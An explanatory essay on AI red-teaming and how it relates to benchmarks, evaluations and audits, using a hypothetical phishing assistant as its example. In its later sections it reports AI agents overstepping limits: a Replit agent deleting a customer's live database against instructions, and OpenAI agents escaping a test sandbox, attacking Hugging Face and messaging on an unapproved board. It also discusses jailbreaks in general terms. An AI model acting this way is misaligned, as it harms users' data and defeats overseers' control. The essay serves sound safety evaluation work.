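# Red-teaming in AI risk assessment, and how it works with benchmarks and audits

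## What red-teaming, benchmarks, evaluations and audits are

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for harmful or unsafe behaviour in an AI system by people or programs that act as adversaries. The testers choose each attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones. AI companies red-team new models before releasing them, and outside researchers also red-team models. The findings inform decisions about whether a system is safe enough to release to the public, as do the results of benchmarks, capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and audits. People often confuse these terms, partly because the methods overlap and partly because "red-teaming" sounds reassuring in a product announcement.

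### The steps of risk management

All of these methods serve risk management, the much older practice of deciding what to do about things that might go wrong. It usually has four steps: identify a risk, analyse how likely and how severe it is, evaluate whether that level is acceptable, and treat the risk if it isn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes a process that differs mostly in its labels. It combines analysis and evaluation into one step, calls treatment "mitigation", and adds governance as a component that supports the rest.

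A hypothetical company has built a writing assistant and worries that it might help novices commit phishing fraud, which uses deceptive emails, messages or websites to trick people into giving up passwords and other sensitive data. To identify the risk properly, the company writes a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. In this case, the person causing harm has no technical skill, the route is a batch of emails that appear to come from a bank, and the resources are a laptop and a few free evenings.

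Analysis means estimating how large this risk is. Suppose 1,000 such people try the fraud each year, and 2% would succeed with only a search engine but 5% would succeed with the assistant. The assistant then accounts for 30 extra frauds a year. If each costs its victim $4,000, the added harm is $120,000 a year. The gap between 2% and 5% is the assistant's uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do something (or in the resulting risk) that comes from access to the AI system.

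Next the company compares the $120,000 with whatever limit it, or a regulator, has set. Some companies, as Bengio and colleagues note, express their tolerance in this marginal form, as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If the figure is too high, the company can train the assistant to refuse, filter its outputs, ban accounts that misuse it, or hold back the release. Then somebody has to check whether any of that worked, and the cycle starts again. (Real analyses are much messier than this. Nobody has a register of would-be fraudsters.)

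"Evaluation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In risk management, it means comparing a risk with a limit. In AI research, it means almost any systematic test of a model or system, including red-teaming and benchmarks.

### Five methods, one phishing assistant

A red team might spend a week talking to the assistant while playing the novice fraudster. The testers might find that it refuses plain requests for a fake bank email but writes a convincing one in a handful of conversations. Those conversations contain jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its safeguards (protections meant to prevent misuse) should block. The company then knows the failure exists and has transcripts to work from, but it doesn't know how often a real novice would happen to trigger it.

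A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on many systems. A benchmark for the assistant could contain 200 requests for fraudulent messages and 100 innocent ones, such as a request for a bank's warning to its customers about scams. If the assistant refuses 188 of the 200, it scores 94% on that part, and the company can compare the number with last month's version or a competitor's product. The innocent requests show whether an assistant gets a high score by refusing everything. The benchmark won't include the unusual conversation that the red team found unless somebody adds it.

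Capability evaluations measure what a system can do when testers try to bring out its best performance. Refusals interfere with this, so the testers would want a copy of the assistant that doesn't refuse. They would also put substantial work into elicitation, which means drawing out a capability or behaviour during a test. They might also run an uplift study, in which one group of novices prepares a mock phishing campaign with the assistant and another does so with only web search. Of the five methods, capability evaluations come closest to supplying the 2% and the 5% in the calculation above.

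A safeguard evaluation tests a model's protections against misuse, including refusals, filters and account bans. Testers want to know how much gets through and how much effort it takes. A post by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about its workshop on AI testing suggests that such evaluations should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison (CSET, 2025). That seems right, because if the unguarded model writes phishing emails no better than a novice could alone, a filter that misses some requests matters little, whereas the same flaw could matter a great deal with a very capable model.

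Audits cover the company as well as its software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four related terms. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and an assessment does either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines whether an organisation's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard. The paper proposes that third parties, meaning people outside the company that built the system, conduct audits with access to non-public information, at one of four levels of assurance.

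Suppose the company in the phishing example states publicly that it tests every release for fraud and closes abusive accounts within a day. An auditor would ask for the test records and account logs, and would interview the staff. The auditor might discover that the version the team tested in March was not the version the company released in April. A red team that only talks to the assistant would struggle to find that out.

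| Method | Question it answers | Who runs it | Does the test adapt to the system? | What comes out | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can an adversary get harmful or unsafe behaviour out of this system? | Company staff, hired experts, crowdworkers, the public, or programs | Yes, from one attempt to the next | Examples of failures, with transcripts | Sending inputs and reading replies; sometimes a version without safeguards |
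| Benchmark | How does the system score on the same tasks as other systems? | Anyone with the tasks and a way to query the system | No | A score | Sending inputs and reading replies |
| Capability evaluation | What can the system do at its best? | The developer or specialist testers, including government ones | Partly: testers tune prompts and tools, while the tasks mostly stay the same | An estimate of ability or uplift | Preferably a version that doesn't refuse, plus tools and computing time |
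| Safeguard evaluation | How well do the protections hold against misuse? | The developer or outside testers, often with a red team | Usually | How much misuse gets through, at what effort | The whole system as users will meet it, ideally with an unguarded version for comparison |
| Audit | Are the company's claims accurate, and do its practices meet a standard? | A qualified party, inside or outside the company | Partly: auditors follow a set process but can adjust its scope | A report with conclusions and a stated degree of confidence | Non-public records and staff, sometimes the model's internals |

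The rows overlap. A safeguard evaluation often consists largely of red-teaming, and an auditor may commission either. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called auditing a "meta-mechanism" because auditors could assess how good a company's red-teaming is. But there is a case for keeping auditing and red-teaming separate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. Staff who expect to be graded have a reason not to mention the weaknesses that a red team most needs to know about.

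### Where the term came from

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in the early 19th century, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s.

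The red team's job was to act as an opponent who fights back, and exercises go wrong when nobody lets it do so. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives the example of Japanese commanders rehearsing the Midway operation in 1942. The presiding officer set aside the umpires' rulings whenever they hurt the Japanese side. When somebody asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for the possibility, and enemy carriers did appear on the flank at Midway.

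Computer security then borrowed the idea, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for testing the security of classified systems. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the meaning the term has since settled on: a group with permission to emulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, to show the organisation what those attacks would do and which defences work.

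*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red-teaming exercises for AI but left open what skills they would take. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues formally recommended that AI developers run "red teaming exercises" and share their methods, perhaps through a professional community that spans several companies. AI companies had published plenty of ethics principles, they argued, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies followed them. They also thought developers were poor at anticipating the risks of their own systems, and that people who hadn't built a system might find it easier to think like an attacker.

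The first large exercises on language models followed in 2022. DeepMind used language models to attack a language model, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack language models and published 38,961 of their attempts. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background had heard the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out that November. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event until then, where attendees had a limited time to attack models from several developers. A US executive order later that year, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times.

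### What counts as red-teaming

By then people had started to use "red-teaming" to mean different things. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises from this period, including those of DeepMind, Anthropic and DEF CON, and found little agreement on goals, team members, access to the model or what to publish afterwards. Only three of the six led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. They accept red-teaming as a "big-tent idea", but argue that offering it as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater".

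AI red-teaming is hard to define partly because the borrowed term doesn't fit AI very well. A cyber red team usually has a definite aim, which is to gain unauthorised access to a system. What it means to "break" a language model depends on what someone wants the model not to do, as CSET points out, and a company selling a product may care about different failures from a defence ministry. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) attributes the vagueness to the practice still taking shape, and notes that writers haven't agreed on whether to hyphenate the term.

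Automation has further blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. An automated search leaves testers with a set of prompts that worked, which they can easily save and run on the next model. Saved prompts can't adapt to a model's responses, so a fixed list of them is a benchmark, even if it is called red-teaming. For example, AdvBench, a set of 500 hostile strings from 2023, is among the major "red teaming datasets" compared in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that automated methods blur red-teaming into safety benchmarking. It limits its detailed discussion to jailbreaking, on the grounds that the term "red-teaming" has become so broad.

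The phishing company could therefore announce that it had "red-teamed the assistant for fraud" whether twenty fraud investigators had spent a month on it or an engineer had run 500 old prompts over lunch.

People also disagree about whether red-teaming has to be adversarial. Most participants at the CSET workshop thought it does, but some red-teamers and researchers think it doesn't, because the term now covers safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker. The broad view has a precedent in the work of the Defense Science Board, which counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, as well as teams that play the enemy, and noted that people already differed over what qualified. In AI, however, the broad usage conflates red-teaming with capability elicitation. "We red-teamed it for phishing" could mean that testers tried to get past the safeguards, or that they switched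 the safeguards off to see how good the emails were. The results of these two tests would bear on different parts of the risk.

Majumdar and colleagues want to widen the term in another direction. They argue that red-teaming began as a way of challenging a plan before anyone commits to it, and that AI companies have narrowed it to testing finished models. A red team in their sense would have asked at the outset whether the writing assistant was a good idea, and kept questioning it through design, data collection and deployment. Their history is persuasive, and their advice to companies may well be right. But if "red-teaming" covers both criticism of a business plan and a week of hostile prompting, readers learn very little from the term about what anybody did. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that AI red-teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, and instead infers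 from practice that its main aim is to cover the whole "harm surface" of a system. The narrower meaning, an adaptive search by testers who act as adversaries, is probably more useful for weighing evidence, since it at least establishes that the testers could respond to what they saw.

Red-teaming can be defined narrowly as a method and still cover more than the AI model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should draw on the older field's tools and habits, including its attention to the parts of a system that aren't AI. If a company connects its assistant to a customer's address book and lets it send email, a red team that tests only the model's replies will miss problems in the software that links the model to the address book and email.

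## How a red-team exercise is run and what it adds to risk identification

A red-team exercise begins with deciding what to test and ideally ends with retesting whatever the company fixed. OpenAI and Microsoft have published fairly full accounts of the steps in between. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes the campaigns that OpenAI has run with outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws on the work of an internal Microsoft team that had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. Because companies have an interest in how their own work looks, both papers are better evidence of what testers do than of how well it works.

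### The steps of an exercise

The phishing company from the previous section first has to choose whether to test the bare language model, the assistant with its filters on, or the finished product that can read customers' email. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a bare model may not work against the finished product.

The company also needs a threat model. Microsoft's team describes a vulnerability by the system, the person using it, the methods that person uses, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the resulting harm. It recommends starting from the harm and working backwards. For the writing assistant, the harm is a stolen bank password, so the testers try to make it write fake bank emails. A team that started from its favourite attack techniques might spend the week on something unrelated to that harm, such as getting the assistant to swear.

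The person in a threat model can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Microsoft's testers also play users who stumble on a failure, and they think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when someone deliberately extracts it. Recent incidents also suggest that accidents deserve attention. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports about AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what tools to use and acts on the results. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing what its user had asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that wiped a database the live website also used. Press reports are not a random sample of failures, but a threat model that included only attackers would have left out most of these incidents.

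Next the company recruits testers. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Testers' knowledge affects which questions they ask and which answers they recognise as dangerous. A fraud investigator, for example, can tell whether a fake bank email would fool anyone. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but has called in specialists for content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate.

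The access testers have also affects what they can find. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do and leaves more room to discover unfamiliar risks, but it behaves differently from the product, and the findings may be obsolete by release. A version with safeguards shows what those safeguards fail to stop. Testing the public product covers everything, including the enforcement of usage policies, but by then real users have it too. Ahmad and colleagues add that a programming interface lets testers run automated attempts in bulk, while the consumer app keeps them closer to what customers will see.

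The organizers then write instructions for the testers. OpenAI leaves these open-ended when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies the subjects, threat models and reporting format when it wants structured results. Since time is limited, testers must also choose between breadth and depth. A practitioner's blog post, *Red-teaming*, gives a cybersecurity example in which a team spends the whole exercise on one type of attack. The team learns a great deal about that attack but doesn't find out whether the model would help someone build a phishing site. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to improve coverage with *STAR*, a Google DeepMind method that generates each tester's instructions from a set of parameters. They report that it covered more of the possible risks and gave more detail about failures, at no extra cost.

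The testers can now start probing. They vary the attempts that partly worked and drop those that didn't, so a lucky result in the first hour can shape the rest of the week. If the assistant is weaker on fake invoices than on fake bank emails, the testers will probably learn more about the invoices.

Testers record their findings as they go. OpenAI asks each tester for the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the type of risk, a severity rating, and notes on how they chose that rating. The transcript lets somebody else check the finding. A consistent format also makes it easier to turn findings into reusable tests.

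Triage means sorting the findings by severity and deciding which ones need action. This takes judgement. OpenAI's staff check whether each example breaks an existing policy, and if no policy covers it, they decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Microsoft had a similar problem with chatbots that talk to people in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or mentions self-harm. Nobody had a ready-made rule for what counts as a bad reply, so the red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate acceptable from risky replies and grade the possible harm.

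Red teams often leave the fixing of problems to others. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. This gives testers some distance from the work they criticise, but it also means that a finding can stall before anyone acts on it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, and concluded that resistance and inertia inside organisations make it less effective. More than half of the interviewees had under a year of red-teaming experience, which probably makes it harder for them to persuade a product manager to delay a launch. Seventeen interviews in one country don't show how common the problem is, though it probably isn't confined to China.

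Finally, the company retests the model. A repair can fail or create a new problem, so Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models. Ahmad and colleagues point out that companies often change a model after release, and the findings of even a good retest may then understate the model's risks or describe problems it no longer has.

### Experts, crowds and programs

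Recruitment probably affects the results more than any other step, because it largely determines how much time and knowledge go into the search. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues sorted red teams into three types: handpicked experts, crowds (paid crowdworkers or people at a live event), and language models that attack other models. The table compares them.

| Testers | Cost | Breadth | Depth |
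|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High per person, and companies rarely publish it | Mostly the subjects the company thought to recruit for | Greatest: experts can pursue a problem for weeks and judge specialised answers |
| Crowds | Low per attempt | Many viewpoints, but attempts cluster on harms that are easy to produce | Shallow: often less than an hour per task |
| Automated attackers | Low per attempt once somebody has built the system, plus computing power | Very many attempts, within the harms that the instructions and scoring cover | Persistent on goals that a program can check, weak where the answer needs human judgement |

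The survey supports most of these entries. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies mentioned red-teaming lasting six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, so adding testers doesn't guarantee that they will find a wider range of harms. Automated testing could also miss harms, because the classifiers that picked out offensive replies were trained on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offence. Feffer and colleagues noticed that nobody had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time, which might combine some of the advantages. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what expert or automated testing cost, so outsiders can't work out what a finding costs with each method.

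The largest direct comparison of manual and automated red-teaming comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand. Automation did best on challenges that called for systematic exploration. On some challenges that needed a creative idea, users who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

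That gap of 22 percentage points probably overstates what automation contributes. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program may well be better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated, partly from the number of requests. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so some of the gap may come from trying more often. They acknowledge that they likely misclassified some manual sessions as automated.

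Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend combining human creativity with automated execution, but their figures don't really support this. Users who mixed the two on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, while those who used only automation solved it 76.9% of the time. The most likely explanation is that people switch to automation after failing by hand, so the mixed group contains the harder cases.

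The challenges on Crucible also suit programs, because each has a definite solution that a computer can confirm. Much of red-teaming can't be checked this way. For example, no program can reliably confirm that a chatbot has said the wrong thing to a grieving user. Microsoft's team splits the work between programs and people. It now relies heavily on PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to generate prompts, run attacks and score replies, and says this covers more risks than people could by hand. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

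Automated attackers also differ from each other. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 automated attacks on a single target with known weaknesses. Attacks run by Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, fully succeeded 85% of the time. Those run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded only 56% of the time, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The more reliable attacker would be better for confirming a known weakness, while the more varied one might be better for discovering unknown weaknesses. Both models are now old and the percentages will have changed, but the trade-off between reliability and variety probably remains.

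### The charge of "security theater"

By 2024, "red-teaming" could mean an hour of testing by crowdworkers or six months by experts, and the public usually couldn't tell which. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, which included tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4, some organisations tested once, while others used each round to decide what to examine next. One exercise looked for risks to national security, but more had broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Reports often didn't say how the company had fixed the problems it found, which made it hard to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

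Of the 104 research papers in the same survey, 69 looked only at harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech or violent images. Just 19 looked only at harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information.

Their phrase "security theater" means security measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. All six exercises found problems, yet none led a company to withhold its model. The researchers suspect this is because a company's own testers have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it can't enforce it. Meanwhile, governments were starting to treat red-teaming as a central safeguard, but their definitions didn't settle who should do it, what they should look for or what should follow from the results.

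That no company withheld a model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies may have fixed the problems well enough to release safely. Nobody can check this from the public reports. Feffer and colleagues note that companies may do more privately, and that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is about how people discuss red-teaming in public.

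Most of the replies concede the point but still defend red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues cite the survey and agree that red-teaming is "not a panacea", adding that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. Majumdar and colleagues favour "violet teaming", which combines finding risks with fixing them. *Red-teaming* argues that an imperfect search still turns "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns", and that the field should professionalise as cybersecurity did, with shared frameworks, certificates and routine exchange of information. These replies show that practitioners claim less for red-teaming than some politicians have, but none shows that a typical exercise makes a product much safer.

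Attempts to standardize red-teaming have so far produced lists of questions. Feffer and colleagues published a set covering the time before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model is being tested, who was left off the team and why, what resources the testers have, who sees the report and who is responsible for fixes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains a similar table, with entries for the system under evaluation, the threat model, the specific vulnerability, the criteria for success, the team and its access. These lists would make exercises easier to compare if companies published their answers. But they don't set a minimum, so a company could answer truthfully even if only one engineer had briefly tested the model.

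### Would another team find the same things?

Two competent teams might test the same model and produce reports with little in common. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the composition of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools can significantly change the outcome.

The most detailed evidence concerns the instructions given to red-teamers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories. For an experiment, they then took five sets of instructions that organisations had used, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical,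 psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same language model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, making 22,500 attacks in total.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. Another language model acted as the judge, deciding whether each response counted as a failure. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). More detail about the target helped with some harms and hindered with others. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% in the middle and 22.7% with the most specific. For autonomy, it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%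 as the instructions became more specific.

The main result was that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. If attacks succeed 17% of the time, those factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

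This comparison is less startling because asking for a different kind of harm changes the subject of the test as well as its wording, and nobody would expect a model to be equally weak on every subject. The findings about examples and definitions concern wording more directly, but they rest on only five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between the five could be responsible. The attackers were also programs, and people may react differently to instructions. These limits don't change the practical lesson from Feffer and colleagues that a success rate published without its instructions is close to meaningless, and that a team that finds few harms of some kind may not have received instructions to look for them.

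In Crucible, fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on. A team that stops after three tries would therefore give a very different account of the same system than one that stops after three hundred. Tools matter for much the same reason, since a program can keep making attempts for hours.

The number of failures a red team reports can also depend on who judges the replies, even when the prompts and replies are the same. Weidinger and colleagues had members of particular demographic groups assess harms aimed at those groups, which produced more sensitive judgements. When assessors disagreed, a further arbitration step took their reasons into account instead of treating the disagreement as noise.

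Individual findings can also be hard to reproduce, and two of Microsoft's cases show why some are harder than others. In one, the team examined a service that used AI to process videos and contained an outdated version of a common video component. That version had a known type of security flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. The flaw could have been confirmed by anyone with the old version, and anyone could check the update.

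In the other case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. An unbiased generator would also produce a female secretary with a male boss some of the time, so bias shows only in the proportions across many pictures. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content in general raises difficulties that ordinary security flaws usually don't: testers often can't tell how likely a prompt is to produce the harm again, or why it did so the first time, and people may disagree about whether the result was harmful.

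This uncertainty also applies to agent failures that look like ordinary software failures. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues recreated this and 95 other reported incidents in an offline environment, and paired each with a control that removed only the suspected cause. In the Replit control, the tests used a temporary database instead of the live one. Newer agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions that recreated the incident and in none of the 15 control sessions.

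The researchers reproduced the harm at least once in 89% of the 108 rebuilt scenarios. But each of the five current models they tested made the reported mistake in only 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Someone who tried one of these scenarios once would usually have seen nothing wrong, and might have dismissed an accurate report. Testers also need controls, because without them a single harmful result doesn't show that the supposed cause was the real one. For automated attacks, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. A program can easily do that many, but it is a lot of repetition for a human expert such as a fraud investigator.

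### Adding a risk to the list

Poor reproducibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare models or estimate how often they fail. It matters less for risk identification, where the aim is to find out what could go wrong. Most red-team findings work as existence proofs. A single transcript in which the assistant writes a convincing fake bank email refutes the claim that it never does so, even if the next ten attempts fail. The company can put the risk on its list straight away and leave the question of frequency to the analysis stage. (Bias is an exception, as the image generator shows, because there the failure is itself a matter of frequency.)

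An open-ended search can also find risks that nobody had listed. When OpenAI's testers tried the speech features of GPT-4o, they found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. There would have been no reason to include this in a benchmark of harmful requests, since the user hadn't requested anything harmful. The finding mattered because a system that can copy a voice could help an impostor. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers most useful when a system does something new and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

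Company safety frameworks, by contrast, generally name a few areas of risk in advance. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

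Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying new kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 monitor two to four areas, typically drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and most don't explain why they left others out. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a process for finding them. No company scored above 10% on incorporating red-team findings into its models of how harm could come about, and none explains in these documents how it would add a newly discovered catastrophic risk to the ones it monitors.

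The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and their practice may be better. OpenAI, for example, names the discovery of new risks as a goal of its external red-teaming, and that red-teaming produced the GPT-4o finding, yet its framework scores no more than 10% on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately chose a demanding standard, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. Some companies, including Anthropic, have revised their frameworks since the assessment. But a company can quietly let a practice lapse if it hasn't committed to it. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from its framework whether this was a lasting practice or a one-off experiment.

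Choosing some risks in advance makes sense because expert time is scarce, the named areas include some of the worst outcomes anyone has imagined, and a company can't set a danger threshold for a harm it hasn't thought of. An open brief doesn't guarantee original findings either. The hurried crowdworkers had one and kept returning to the same easy harms. But a company could keep its fixed areas and also give a few testers several weeks with no assigned topic, as long as it names someone with the authority to add their findings to the list.

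## From red-team findings to benchmarks, and what fixed tests miss

A red-team finding concerns one version of a model. Some companies now release a new version every few weeks, and a fraud investigator would waste time rediscovering the same failure in each of them. So these companies turn some findings into tests that a program can repeat on later models, as OpenAI did after GPT-4o imitated a user's voice.

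### From one transcript to a test set

Suppose a tester disguises a request and gets a company's assistant to write a phishing email that impersonates a bank. Before building a test from this transcript, the company has to decide which weakness it shows. The assistant might have a weakness for bank emails, for messages that impersonate any organisation, or for that particular disguise. One transcript isn't enough to tell, so the testers try the same disguise on other requests and the same request in other disguises. If the disguise also produces fake invoices and fake parcel notices, the test should probably cover impersonation in general.

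Someone then writes variants of the prompt, changing the organisation, the language, the wording and the length of the conversation until there are, say, 60 prompts. A single prompt would be close to useless, because an assistant could fail it by chance or pass it because an engineer had fixed its response to that one prompt. The set also needs harmless counterparts, to catch an assistant that refuses everything. A careful team withholds ten of the variants from the engineers who will fix the assistant, so that it can check whether the fix works on prompts they never saw.

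The scoring rule is harder to write than it looks, because an assistant can refuse in its first sentence and supply the email in its second, or write an email too clumsy to fool anybody. The company has to decide which of these count as failures, and its judge (usually another language model) has to apply that decision consistently over time. If the company replaces the judge, it can no longer compare new scores with old ones, even if the prompts stay the same. Once it has settled the prompts, the rule, the judge and the number of repeats, it runs the set unchanged on every new model.

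In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers improvised attacks against the company's models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety benchmarks on 24 language models in *HELM Safety*, and one of the five takes its prompts from those attacks. The attacks have thus become a standard test for other developers' models too.

Accidents can become tests too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, has a section on unintended communication between agents and another on whether the model declines to exploit a planted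 temptation in difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI had probably turned the incident into tests within two months.

### What a company gains and loses by repeating a test

Repeated tests are good at catching regressions, which are failures that return or first appear in a newer version. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, gives an example. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether an agent will help someone evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every request, even with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them with the filters also off.

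SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests, and released the model on November 17. The variants with full production safeguards had refused everything throughout, so ordinary users might never have noticed the difference. But the model's own refusals would matter a great deal if someone got past the filters or OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer.

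A red team could have found the same weakness, but it would have had more trouble showing that the weakness was new, because that requires having put the same requests to earlier models. The case also shows the limits of a simple scoring rule, since some of the replies that weren't refusals steered the work towards harmless material. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, although the help might still transfer to something harmful.

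Fixed tests are also cheap. A program can run the phishing company's 60 prompts in minutes, on its own assistant and on every competitor's.

The company loses the tester's ability to follow up. A fraud investigator who noticed that the assistant had become strict about banks but careless about tax offices would try more prompts about tax offices. A program sends the same 60 prompts in the same order, whatever the assistant replies. If none of them mentions a tax office, the assistant can get a perfect score and still write fake tax demands for anyone who asks.

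Fixed scoring rules also influence which harms a benchmark includes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis, whose requests already include common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because much depends on context. Artificial Analysis intends to add such areas later. Starting with harms that people agree on is sensible, but a customer choosing a chatbot for a school could easily assume that a high "safety" score covers manipulation.

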